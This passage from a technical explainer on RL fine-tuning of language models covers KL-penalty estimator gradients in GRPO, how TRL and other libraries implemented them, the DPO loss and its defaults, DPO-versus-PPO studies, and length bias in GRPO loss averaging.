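If the logit rises slightly, the log probability of A rises by 0.2 times that amount and the log probability of B falls by 0.8 times. Differentiating K1 gives the same values, 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The policy generates A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so the average gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero. With K1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise to each update but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model, however large β is.

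Differentiating K3 multiplies the same two numbers by 1 − w, which gives 0.075 for A and 1.2 for B, with an average of 0.300. This average is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), not the intended one. The reversed divergence averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's.

The error arises because an average depends both on the values and on how often each value occurs. Changing the logit changes both, but by the time the code computes the loss, the policy has already generated its tokens. Automatic differentiation therefore registers only the change in the values. The full gradient is

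gradient of the average of K = average of ∇K + average of (K ∇log π)

The term K ∇log π accounts for the change in how often the policy generates each token. A penalty in the loss supplies only ∇K, while a penalty in the reward supplies only K ∇log π, because the algorithm multiplies each reward by ∇log π, the direction that makes the token more likely. With K1, the reward penalty is enough because ∇K averages zero and K ∇log π averages the full 0.222, so the older PPO recipe had the right gradient. With K3, the two terms average 0.300 and −0.078, and only their sum, 0.222, is correct.

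K2 has the opposite property from K1. It gives the wrong average, 0.172, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient.

Tang and Munos (2025) proved these results for all three estimators in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They named TRL and Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, among the open-source projects that might be affected, and found the same design in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in later papers that borrowed from it. They also showed that the penalty in K3 comes entirely from w − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves K3's average unchanged but multiplies its gradient by that constant. Halving the term in the example would leave the estimate at 0.193 and reduce the gradient to 0.150. The constant affects only noise when K3 is used to measure a divergence,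 but in a loss it also sets the strength of the penalty.

Training against the reversed divergence leads to a different policy. In the earlier trousers example, the best policy under the intended penalty chose "Fix the hole." 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.2. Under the reversed penalty, with each answer treated as a single choice, the figures are 71% and 91%. The two penalties give similar results when β is high and the policy stays close to the reference model, but the results differ more as the policy moves away.

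### When the policy is near the reference model

The two-token example shows the same pattern. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.6, the true gradient is 0.097 and K3's is 0.100. At 0.99, the true gradient is 0.045 and K3's is 0.490.

K3's gradient is also very noisy when the policy generates A with probability 0.99. Differentiating K3 gives 0.005 for a sample of A and 48.5 for a sample of B, which occurs about once in 100 samples. Differentiating K2 gives 3.9 for a sample of B. K3's low noise as an estimate of the KL is therefore a poor guide to the noise in its gradient.

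Tang and Munos tested language models in both situations. In one experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. With β at 0.001, putting K3 in the loss earned about the same reward as using a correct gradient, at any given distance from the reference model. They attributed this to the policy staying so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal.

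In the other experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model. The two models started far apart, and there was no reward. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence between them, while K3 made little progress. The error is at its most serious here because reducing the divergence is the whole objective. Tang and Munos suspected that long reasoning runs, where the policy can move a long way, might also be affected, but they didn't test any.

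They regard the implementations as containing a bug, though whether that is the right word depends on what the code was intended to do. The code correctly implements the GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath*. But the paper presents the formula as a way to penalize the intended divergence, and it doesn't do that when software differentiates it. A library that faithfully reproduces a paper can therefore inherit an error that neither testing the code nor reading the documentation would reveal.

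### Four configurations in practice

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH in four configurations, with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. They used RLOO's baseline, five answers per problem and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The gradients in this table come from the two-token example, where the correct value is 0.222.

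| Configuration | Gradient in the example | Training, as Shah and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

K1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and it did in the stable Qwen runs. Shah and colleagues think the added noise made the other runs unstable. Llama was more sensitive than Qwen and was unstable at three of the four values.

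They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to large bias and noise. The negative gradient in the example suggests, more specifically, that the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. K1 gives a bonus for tokens that have become rarer, which encourages the policy to use them again. K3 is never negative, which is useful in a measurement but means it can't provide this bonus in the reward. Its penalty is 0.584 for B and only 0.095 for A, so the policy learns to generate B even less often.

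Training was stable with both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward led to higher accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was on average 6.21% higher on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% higher on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the model hadn't trained on. For Llama, it was 15.94% higher on mathematics and 3.65% higher on science. These improvements are relative, so 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%.

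Using K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy for both models, but the gain was larger on unfamiliar subjects for Qwen and on familiar ones for Llama. This makes it hard to say what the correct gradient improves. Shah and colleagues also measured how varied the policies' answers were and how far the policies had moved, and found that neither directly explained the difference in accuracy.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence that the gradient matters. They put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. On Qwen at β = 0.1, both configurations beat K3 in the loss alone. Using K3 in both places gave the best result of all the configurations on the science questions, so K3 is usable once the code includes the missing term.

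### Comparing the two studies

Tang and Munos found little difference between using K3 in the loss and using a correct gradient, while Shah and colleagues found a consistent difference. Both groups used models of similar size and the same 7,500 training problems, so neither model size nor training data explains the disagreement.

One possible explanation is that Shah and colleagues' lowest β was 50 times the 0.001 used in Tang and Munos's comparison. A higher β should keep the policy closer to the reference model, where the two divergences agree. But it also gives the penalty more weight in each update, so errors in its gradient have more effect. At 0.001, the penalty may have been too weak for its form to matter much.

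The studies also measured different things. Tang and Munos compared rewards at the same distance from the reference model, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy at the same β. If K3 in the loss restrains the policy by a different amount at a given β, as it does in the trousers example, both results can be true. Shah and colleagues found that lower β gave higher accuracy, so a configuration that restrained the policy more would score worse for that reason alone.

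Their results are a good reason not to treat the configurations as interchangeable at the same β. They are weaker evidence that K3 in the loss would still perform worse if β were tuned separately for each configuration, since the best value for either one may be below 0.05.

The two setups being compared also differ in which tokens contribute to each token's gradient. With K1 in the reward, the gradient includes the log ratios of all later tokens, because each token affects what the policy writes next, while with K3 in the loss it includes only that token's own divergence. Strictly, K3 in the loss doesn't minimize the reversed divergence over whole answers either, because the policy, not the reference model, generates the text before each token.

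Tang and Munos found that accounting for later tokens sped up imitation of the larger model. Zhang and Ba argue against doing this in reasoning tasks, because in an answer of 1,000 tokens, the penalty on the first token would include 1,000 log ratios, few of which have much to do with that token. They found that WARP, a method that penalizes whole answers, averaged 10.6% on seven question-answering datasets in which the model could use a search engine, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty, so the gap can't be due to this choice alone.

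Zhang and Ba also give some evidence that the reversed divergence might be a good choice in its own right. To compare the two divergences without the errors of K1 and K3, they computed exact values for the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimated the rest. On the search tasks, the policy averaged 42.3% with the reversed divergence and 36.4% with the intended one. The reversed divergence also kept the policy's choices more varied for most of training. Adding a term that encourages variety raised the result for the intended divergence to 42.5%, so the direction of the divergence may matter mainly through its effect on variety. These results show that a mathematically correct gradient doesn't guarantee better performance, though they cover only one base model and one type of task.

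### Repairs

The simplest fix is to put K1 back in the reward. Shah and colleagues recommend making configurations with correct gradients the default, and they list the settings that three libraries need to use K1 in the reward. verl and SkyRL each need two settings. OpenRLHF needs one, provided the KL loss stays off. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

Someone who wants to keep K3 in the loss can multiply it by

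π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_fixed(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_fixed is the same probability with its derivative switched off. The ratio always equals one, so it doesn't change the value of the loss. But differentiating it adds the missing K ∇log π, and in the two-token example 0.300 becomes 0.222. Zhang and Ba call the result K3++. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes K3+, which reports the value of K3 but takes its gradient from K2.

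These repairs assume that the current policy generated the answers. When a run makes several updates with the same batch, the later updates use tokens from a slightly older policy. The correction divides by the older policy's probability instead, so the ratio can differ from one. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model released in December 2025, used such a correction, which also repairs K3's gradient.

NVIDIA's NeMo-RL was among the first frameworks to try the corrected gradient. In June 2025, the month Tang and Munos posted their paper, a developer added it as an option and then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain, according to Pan. On June 24, 2026, a fix to the KL code applied it to every run with a KL penalty. Withdrawing it was reasonable if the aim was better scores, and is consistent with what Tang and Munos found near the reference model. Applying it to every run makes sense if a setting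 called a KL penalty should penalize the KL divergence, whether or not scores improve.

In October 2025, Jian Hu was still asking, in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025), which of the three estimators belonged in the loss for methods such as GRPO. Hu is the lead author of *OpenRLHF*, so the question was unsettled for library maintainers as well as users.

TRL instead made zero the default KL coefficient (β) for GRPO, a change Pan dates to May 30, 2025, 12 days before Tang and Munos posted the paper that names the library. Anyone who used the default after that had no KL penalty, and so no faulty gradient. TRL added the DeepSeek-V3.2 correction on December 8, 2025, six days after the model's report appeared, and applies it by default when the user sets β above zero.

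Between those two dates, TRL users who turned the penalty on could still get the uncorrected version, which makes older results harder to interpret. If a paper reports GRPO with β = 0.04, a reader still needs the library version to know which gradient that coefficient multiplied. The same problem affects NeMo-RL runs from before and after its 2026 fix.

### Whether to keep the penalty

Removing the penalty avoids the choice of estimator. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, a training recipe from March 2025, dropped it to save memory and to let the policy explore further. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves it out for simplicity and to save memory. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that four were trained without the KL term. The other nine didn't necessarily keep it, since some of the reports contain few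 details about training.

Shah and colleagues' own results give some support for removing the KL penalty. Accuracy generally fell as β rose, even with the correct gradient. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, a correct penalty did better than a faulty one, but the run with no penalty did best.

The results were different when training was asynchronous, with some machines generating answers while others updated the policy, so that the answers came from older versions of it. Shah and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a number puzzle, using answers from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept it stable at a β of only 0.005. Large training runs often use asynchronous updates to save time, so this exception applies to many of the runs where a failure would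 be most expensive.

Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of an attempt. That experiment trained models from scratch with no separate reference model, so the penalty applied to movement away from the policy that had generated the data, still with *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04. The result supports limiting how far a policy moves between batches, but not necessarily keeping it near its starting point.

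*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, so its KL penalty still served the original purpose of keeping the policy where the reward model's scores were valid. A program that checks mathematical answers gives valid scores however far the policy has moved, so the remaining reasons for a penalty with such rewards are to keep training stable and protect the model's other abilities.

TRL's default coefficient of zero suits that case, but its GRPO trainer also accepts learned reward models. A user who replaces the answer checker with a reward model and changes nothing else will therefore train without the KL penalty in the setting it was designed for.

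## The DPO trainer

PPO and GRPO require the policy to generate answers throughout training, and something has to score each one. DPO instead trains the policy on a stored set of preference pairs, with a loss almost as simple as a reward model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the same penalized reward that PPO maximizes, so DPO inherits the assumptions behind that reward and adds some of its own.

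### From a penalized reward to a loss

The classic recipe looks for the policy with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over the policy's own answers. This already assumes that one score can describe what people want, and that KL divergence is the right way to measure how far the policy has moved.

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms fit into a single logarithm, and the quantity to minimize is the average of

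log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the expression under the policy were a set of probabilities, but it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), fixes that. Z(x) is called the partition function. It depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the one already given for PPO, with Z(x) written out:

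π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

This step requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. It also assumes that training can reach π*, although a real network may not be able to represent it exactly.

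In the trousers example, the answers score 2 and 1 and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, log Z is 1.62 and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding 1.62 to each recovers the original scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

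L = − average of log σ(β log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − β log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)])

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π_ref) as the score. It relies on all the Bradley-Terry assumptions about judges, including that their preferences contain no cycles. Sun and colleagues found comparisons between answers to different prompts useful for reward models, but DPO can't use them because the normalizing term Z depends on the prompt and wouldn't cancel.

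The derivation also assumes that the pairs cover the answers that matter. Without that coverage it doesn't lead to the intended policy, because the loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers from the reference model and having people compare them. They also allow for reusing public datasets, and suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers if the model that wrote the data isn't available.

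### One update with β at 0.1

Suppose that partway through training, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about one twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, a gap of 5. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives a scaled margin of 0.5. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log(0.62), or 0.47.

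The gradient for this pair is

−β σ(−0.5) [∇log π(y_chosen | x) − ∇log π(y_rejected | x)]

As in reward-model training, the correction is proportional to the probability given to the wrong choice, here σ(−0.5), or 0.38. Multiplying by β gives a weight of 0.038, which the update applies both to making the chosen answer more likely and to making the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the σ factor could make the model's text degenerate. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has a factor of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

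A β of 0.1 is a weaker restraint than it may appear. In PPO, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, but in DPO the Bradley-Terry formula fixes that scale. If 73% of people prefer "Fix the hole.", the loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 1, which is a gap of 10 between the log-ratios when β = 0.1. The best policy would then give that answer 99.995% of the time. At β = 0.5 it would do so 88% of the time, and at β = 1 it would do so 73% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it.

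Large gaps are also easy to reach with long answers, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a gap of 10 requires an average change in log-probability of only 0.025 per token. In real runs, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data probably limit how far the policy moves at least as much as β does.

Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the data and β together determine the solution DPO trains toward. PPO, by contrast, measures divergence from the reference model on newly generated answers during training, and some implementations adjust β in response.

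### What the trainer fixed

In an early version of Hugging Face's page on the DPO trainer, β defaults to 0.1 and the loss to "sigmoid", with a hinge loss as the only alternative. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the trainer creates one. The dataset needs columns for the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In a later version, β has moved to a separate configuration object, `DPOConfig`, but Hugging Face's example still sets it to 0.1.

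That value comes from the DPO paper, which used 0.1 for everything except summaries of Reddit posts, where it used 0.5. The instructions for the paper's reference code, in a GitHub copy titled *direct preference optimization*, describe 0.1 to 0.5 as "a good starting point". TRL's early documentation gives the same range as typical, and other libraries copied it. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, part of torchtune, and Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* are both documented as based on TRL's code and have the same range and default.

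The evidence for setting β to 0.1 was thin. Rafailov and colleagues say they "did not meaningfully tune" β in their summarization experiments and suggest that DPO might do even better with tuning. They tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 on film reviews to plot how much reward DPO earned at different distances from the reference model, not to find the best value for a chatbot.

The early DPO trainer took its default learning rate, 5e-5, from Hugging Face's general training settings. This is 50 times the rate in the DPO paper, so a user who copied β from the paper but kept the default learning rate would have run a very different experiment. The trainer now has its own default of 1e-6, the paper's value.

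For each prompt, the reference code stored a list of answers, a list of pairs drawn from them, and a target answer for supervised fine-tuning. TRL's format has one row per pair and repeats the prompt if it has several pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had also derived a version of the loss for full rankings, but TRL's columns can't hold a ranking.

TRL's treatment of the reference model changed more in the instructions than in the code. On the early page, Hugging Face tells users to begin with supervised fine-tuning so that the preference data resembles what the model already produces. In the current quick-start example, it passes a released Qwen model straight to the trainer, which uses that model's initial state as the reference. Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned the model, but the example has no step to adapt it to the preference data.

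### The Zephyr recipe

Few people had success with DPO at first. According to Lambert, it took until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) published a working recipe, along with the code, data and trained model. The team, mostly from Hugging Face, included von Werra and Kashif Rasul, who contributed the DPO trainer to TRL. The team also thanks three of DPO's inventors for their advice.

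Hugging Face's H4 team built Zephyr-7B from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models and rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They used a random answer instead of the worst one to make the task harder and the data more varied.

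This conversion discards the ratings, and with them the strength of each preference. No human compared the answers, which came from other models. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the answers come from the reference model.

| | DPO paper | Zephyr | TRL default in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1; 0.5 for summaries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss | Sigmoid | Sigmoid | Sigmoid |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 5e-7 | 1e-6 |
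| Optimizer | RMSprop | AdamW | AdamW |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 | 8 per device |
| Warm-up | 150 steps | First 10% of steps | None |

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s. An academic group could afford that, and the result made DPO look like a way for small models to compete with much larger ones.

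Tunstall and colleagues' ablations support the order of the steps better than they support the settings. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding one pass of DPO raised this to 7.00. DPO without fine-tuning scored 4.76, and that model followed the chat format poorly. On AlpacaEval, adding one pass of DPO to the fine-tuned model raised the win rate only from 85.65% to 86.07%, well within the margin of error. They varied the number of passes but report no results for other values of β. Since GPT-4 rated the training data and judged both benchmarks, some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's biases, a limitation they acknowledge.

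The recipe spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits Zephyr with starting a series of popular models trained with DPO or its variants, including Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B. TRL's quick-start example still uses a version of UltraFeedback reduced to pairs.

### Near-certain preferences

As with a reward model, a pair that appears only once in the data looks like a unanimous preference, and its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the loss for a single pair is

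log(1 + (b / a)^β)

where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. It reaches zero when b is zero, whatever the value of β. The coefficient that should keep the policy near the reference model therefore has no effect on where training would eventually end. A separate reward model is less exposed to this problem, because in practice it gives finite scores that the KL penalty can outweigh.

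Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a target. Lambert writes its loss as

(gap − 1 / (2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, the same as the gap in the worked update above. IPO would leave that gap unchanged and would shrink it if it grew larger, while DPO would keep widening it.

Zephyr gives some evidence that this overfitting is less harmful than it sounds. The policy ranked the training pairs perfectly after one pass of DPO, but the best model came from three passes. However, when Tunstall and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for more than one pass, longer DPO training lowered the scores. Their benchmarks measured helpfulness in chat and may have missed damage elsewhere.

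In TRL, switching to IPO requires editing only one word, but it also changes what β means. With the sigmoid loss, β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference model. With IPO, it sets the target gap. With the hinge loss, it is the reciprocal of the margin, so at the default β of 0.1 a pair stops contributing once its gap reaches 10. Comparing the three losses at that default therefore also varies how strongly each one pushes the model.

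TRL also has a loss called "robust" for datasets with wrong labels. Its `label_smoothing` setting is the probability that a label is wrong. The paper that introduced the loss recommends 0.1 as a typical value, but the trainer's default is zero, which treats every label as correct.

### Chosen answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same gap as +2 and −3, and the same loss of 0.47. But in the first case, the policy has become about 55 times less likely to produce the preferred answer.

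Lambert shows a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened while the probability of the chosen answers drifted down. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. TRL records the log-probability of the chosen answers during training, along with the gap and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. Someone who watched only the last two during such a run would think it was going well.

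When both answers in a pair become less likely, some other answers must become more likely, because probabilities add up to one. The loss doesn't determine which ones. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three answers. The reference model never produces the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first beats the second. A policy that produces the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time minimizes the DPO loss. PPO couldn't reach this policy, because the KL penalty for an answer the reference model never produces is infinite.

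The example is less decisive than it looks because DPO's derivation explicitly excludes reference probabilities of zero. If the third answer had even a tiny reference probability, some reward model that fits the data equally well would lead PPO to the same policy as DPO. In practice, PPO generates answers outside the dataset during training and is penalized for them through the KL term, whereas DPO trains only on answers in the dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO's policy from producing them.

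IPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on the gap. Other losses in TRL, such as NCA, work on the probability of each answer separately. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which addresses a different weakness, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. TRL's `sigmoid_norm` option uses SimPO's length normalization. KTO uses single labeled answers instead of pairs, so it has its own trainer. In March 2026, Hugging Face listed KTO as a candidate for TRL's stable set, and by version 1.11.0 PyPI listed its trainer alongside the DPO trainer.

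### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on film reviews, the task from TRL's first showcase. They had GPT-2 Large write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to turn each set of four into six preference pairs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores. DPO beat both a PPO baseline with TRL's default settings and one the researchers tuned themselves, with normalized rewards and batches of 1,024, so poor defaults don't explain the result.

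The PPO baselines were weaker on the other tasks. On Reddit summaries, with a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Huang and colleagues later reached nearly 80% with PPO and a model of similar size, although with a different judging setup. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues took a PPO model from trlX's examples but couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO, so the dialogue experiment shows that DPO works but doesn't compare it with a working PPO model.

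Xu and colleagues tested whether better PPO training would change the outcome. They built on DeepSpeed-Chat's code and added three techniques in turn: rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. They trained their dialogue models from Llama 2 7B and their programming models from Code Llama 34B. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue, and the programming figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts.

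| | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.611 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO in repeated rounds | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| PPO, advantages rescaled | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| PPO, larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| PPO, moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

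In each of the repeated rounds, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the labeled answers. On programming, this version of DPO did far better than basic PPO but far worse than fully tuned PPO, so a comparison with a weakly tuned PPO baseline would have wrongly favored DPO. On dialogue, even basic PPO beat DPO, and tuning added little.

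The gap in dialogue was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers directly. It preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO's lead over DPO trained in repeated rounds was smaller still, at 36% to 28%.

On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, ordinary DPO solved none, compared with 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% for PPO. Xu and colleagues trained the DPO model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass through the data it wrote meaningless fragments of code. With PPO, the model was trained on programs it generated itself, using their test results as feedback, so the experiment compares fixed and fresh data as much as it compares the two algorithms. The ablation of training settings covers only PPO, so a better β or learning rate for DPO might have narrowed the gap.

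In their safety experiment, DPO's results depended heavily on the data. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, the trained model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's answers were much more helpful. In this experiment, it therefore helped to follow TRL's early advice to fine-tune on the data first.

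*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data brought improvements of up to 8%. Lambert, who worked on both that study and Zephyr, thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Cost and current use

DPO's strongest advantage is practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable to train. DPO needs two models instead of PPO's four and generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so a user can compute its probabilities once and remove it from memory, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half. TRL supports this but leaves it off by default. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the reference code took about 2 hours and 45 minutes on four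 A100s.

DPO also avoids a source of instability in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO needs a value model or some other baseline partly to estimate the Z(x) term, and that a poor estimate makes its updates noisy. The term cancels exactly in DPO. This matters most to people without the experience to tune PPO. The comparison with a carefully tuned PPO run is of little use to them, because their own run might score closer to the 18.0% in Xu and colleagues' table than to the 44.4%.

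Lambert judged in 2026 that DPO can produce a solid model but not the strongest one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Several open models from 2025 were still trained with it, including SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, where it was applied to reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's training also drew on a finding that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. One dataset based on this finding paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

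Other developers changed parts of DPO that the trainer kept fixed. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined the DPO loss with a second loss for classifying single answers as good or bad. For LFM2, Liquid AI normalized the loss by length and used partly fresh data, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

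## Averaging the loss over tokens in GRPO

Unlike DPO, GRPO uses answers that the policy generates during training, and implementations have to combine the losses of thousands of tokens into a single number. This takes one line of code, which differs between libraries even though the algorithm has the same name in each.

### From a group of answers to one loss

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, eight by default in TRL. A program or a reward model scores them, and the code compares each score with the rest of the group:

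A_i = (R_i − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem. Two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and two are wrong and receive 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, because there is no value model to estimate a separate one for each token. If all four answers were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

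Each token then has its own loss, ℓ, with the same clipping as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* averaged these losses within each answer first, and then across the answers. For G answers, where answer i has n_i tokens, this gives

L = (1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}

The obvious alternative is to add up all the token losses and divide once by the total number of tokens:

L = (Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}) / (Σ_i n_i)

Now suppose the two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, as do the two correct answers. The table shows how much each token and each answer counts in the loss. The last row shows the result of dividing by a constant instead, here four answers times a limit of 2,000 tokens.

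| Averaging | Token in a short answer | Token in a long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer first | 0.25% | 0.025% | 25% | 25% |
| Over all tokens | 0.045% | 0.045% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Division by a constant | 0.0125% | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |

Averaging the loss within each answer gives every answer equal weight, so if one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore pushes the policy away from short wrong answers more strongly than from long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, training pushes the policy more strongly toward the short ones.

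A policy gradient update should make a whole answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the mathematics gives no reason to divide that sum by the answer's length. Dividing it has the same effect as shrinking the advantage, to −0.01 for the short wrong answer and −0.001 for the long one.

Averaging over all tokens removes the tenfold difference. Length still has some influence, because a long answer increases the total token count, which divides every token's loss. In a batch of thousands of answers, one answer hardly changes that count, so the remaining bias should be small. Dividing by a constant instead of the token count removes the bias completely.

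### The Dr. GRPO correction

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth may have come from GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its length.

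Liu and colleagues also examined the open-source PPO implementations in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two reasoning projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's formula adds up the token losses in an answer without dividing by its length, but all five implementations did divide. They say this mismatch predates GRPO's publication, and they suspect that developers carried over a habit from pretraining, where every training text is packed to the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

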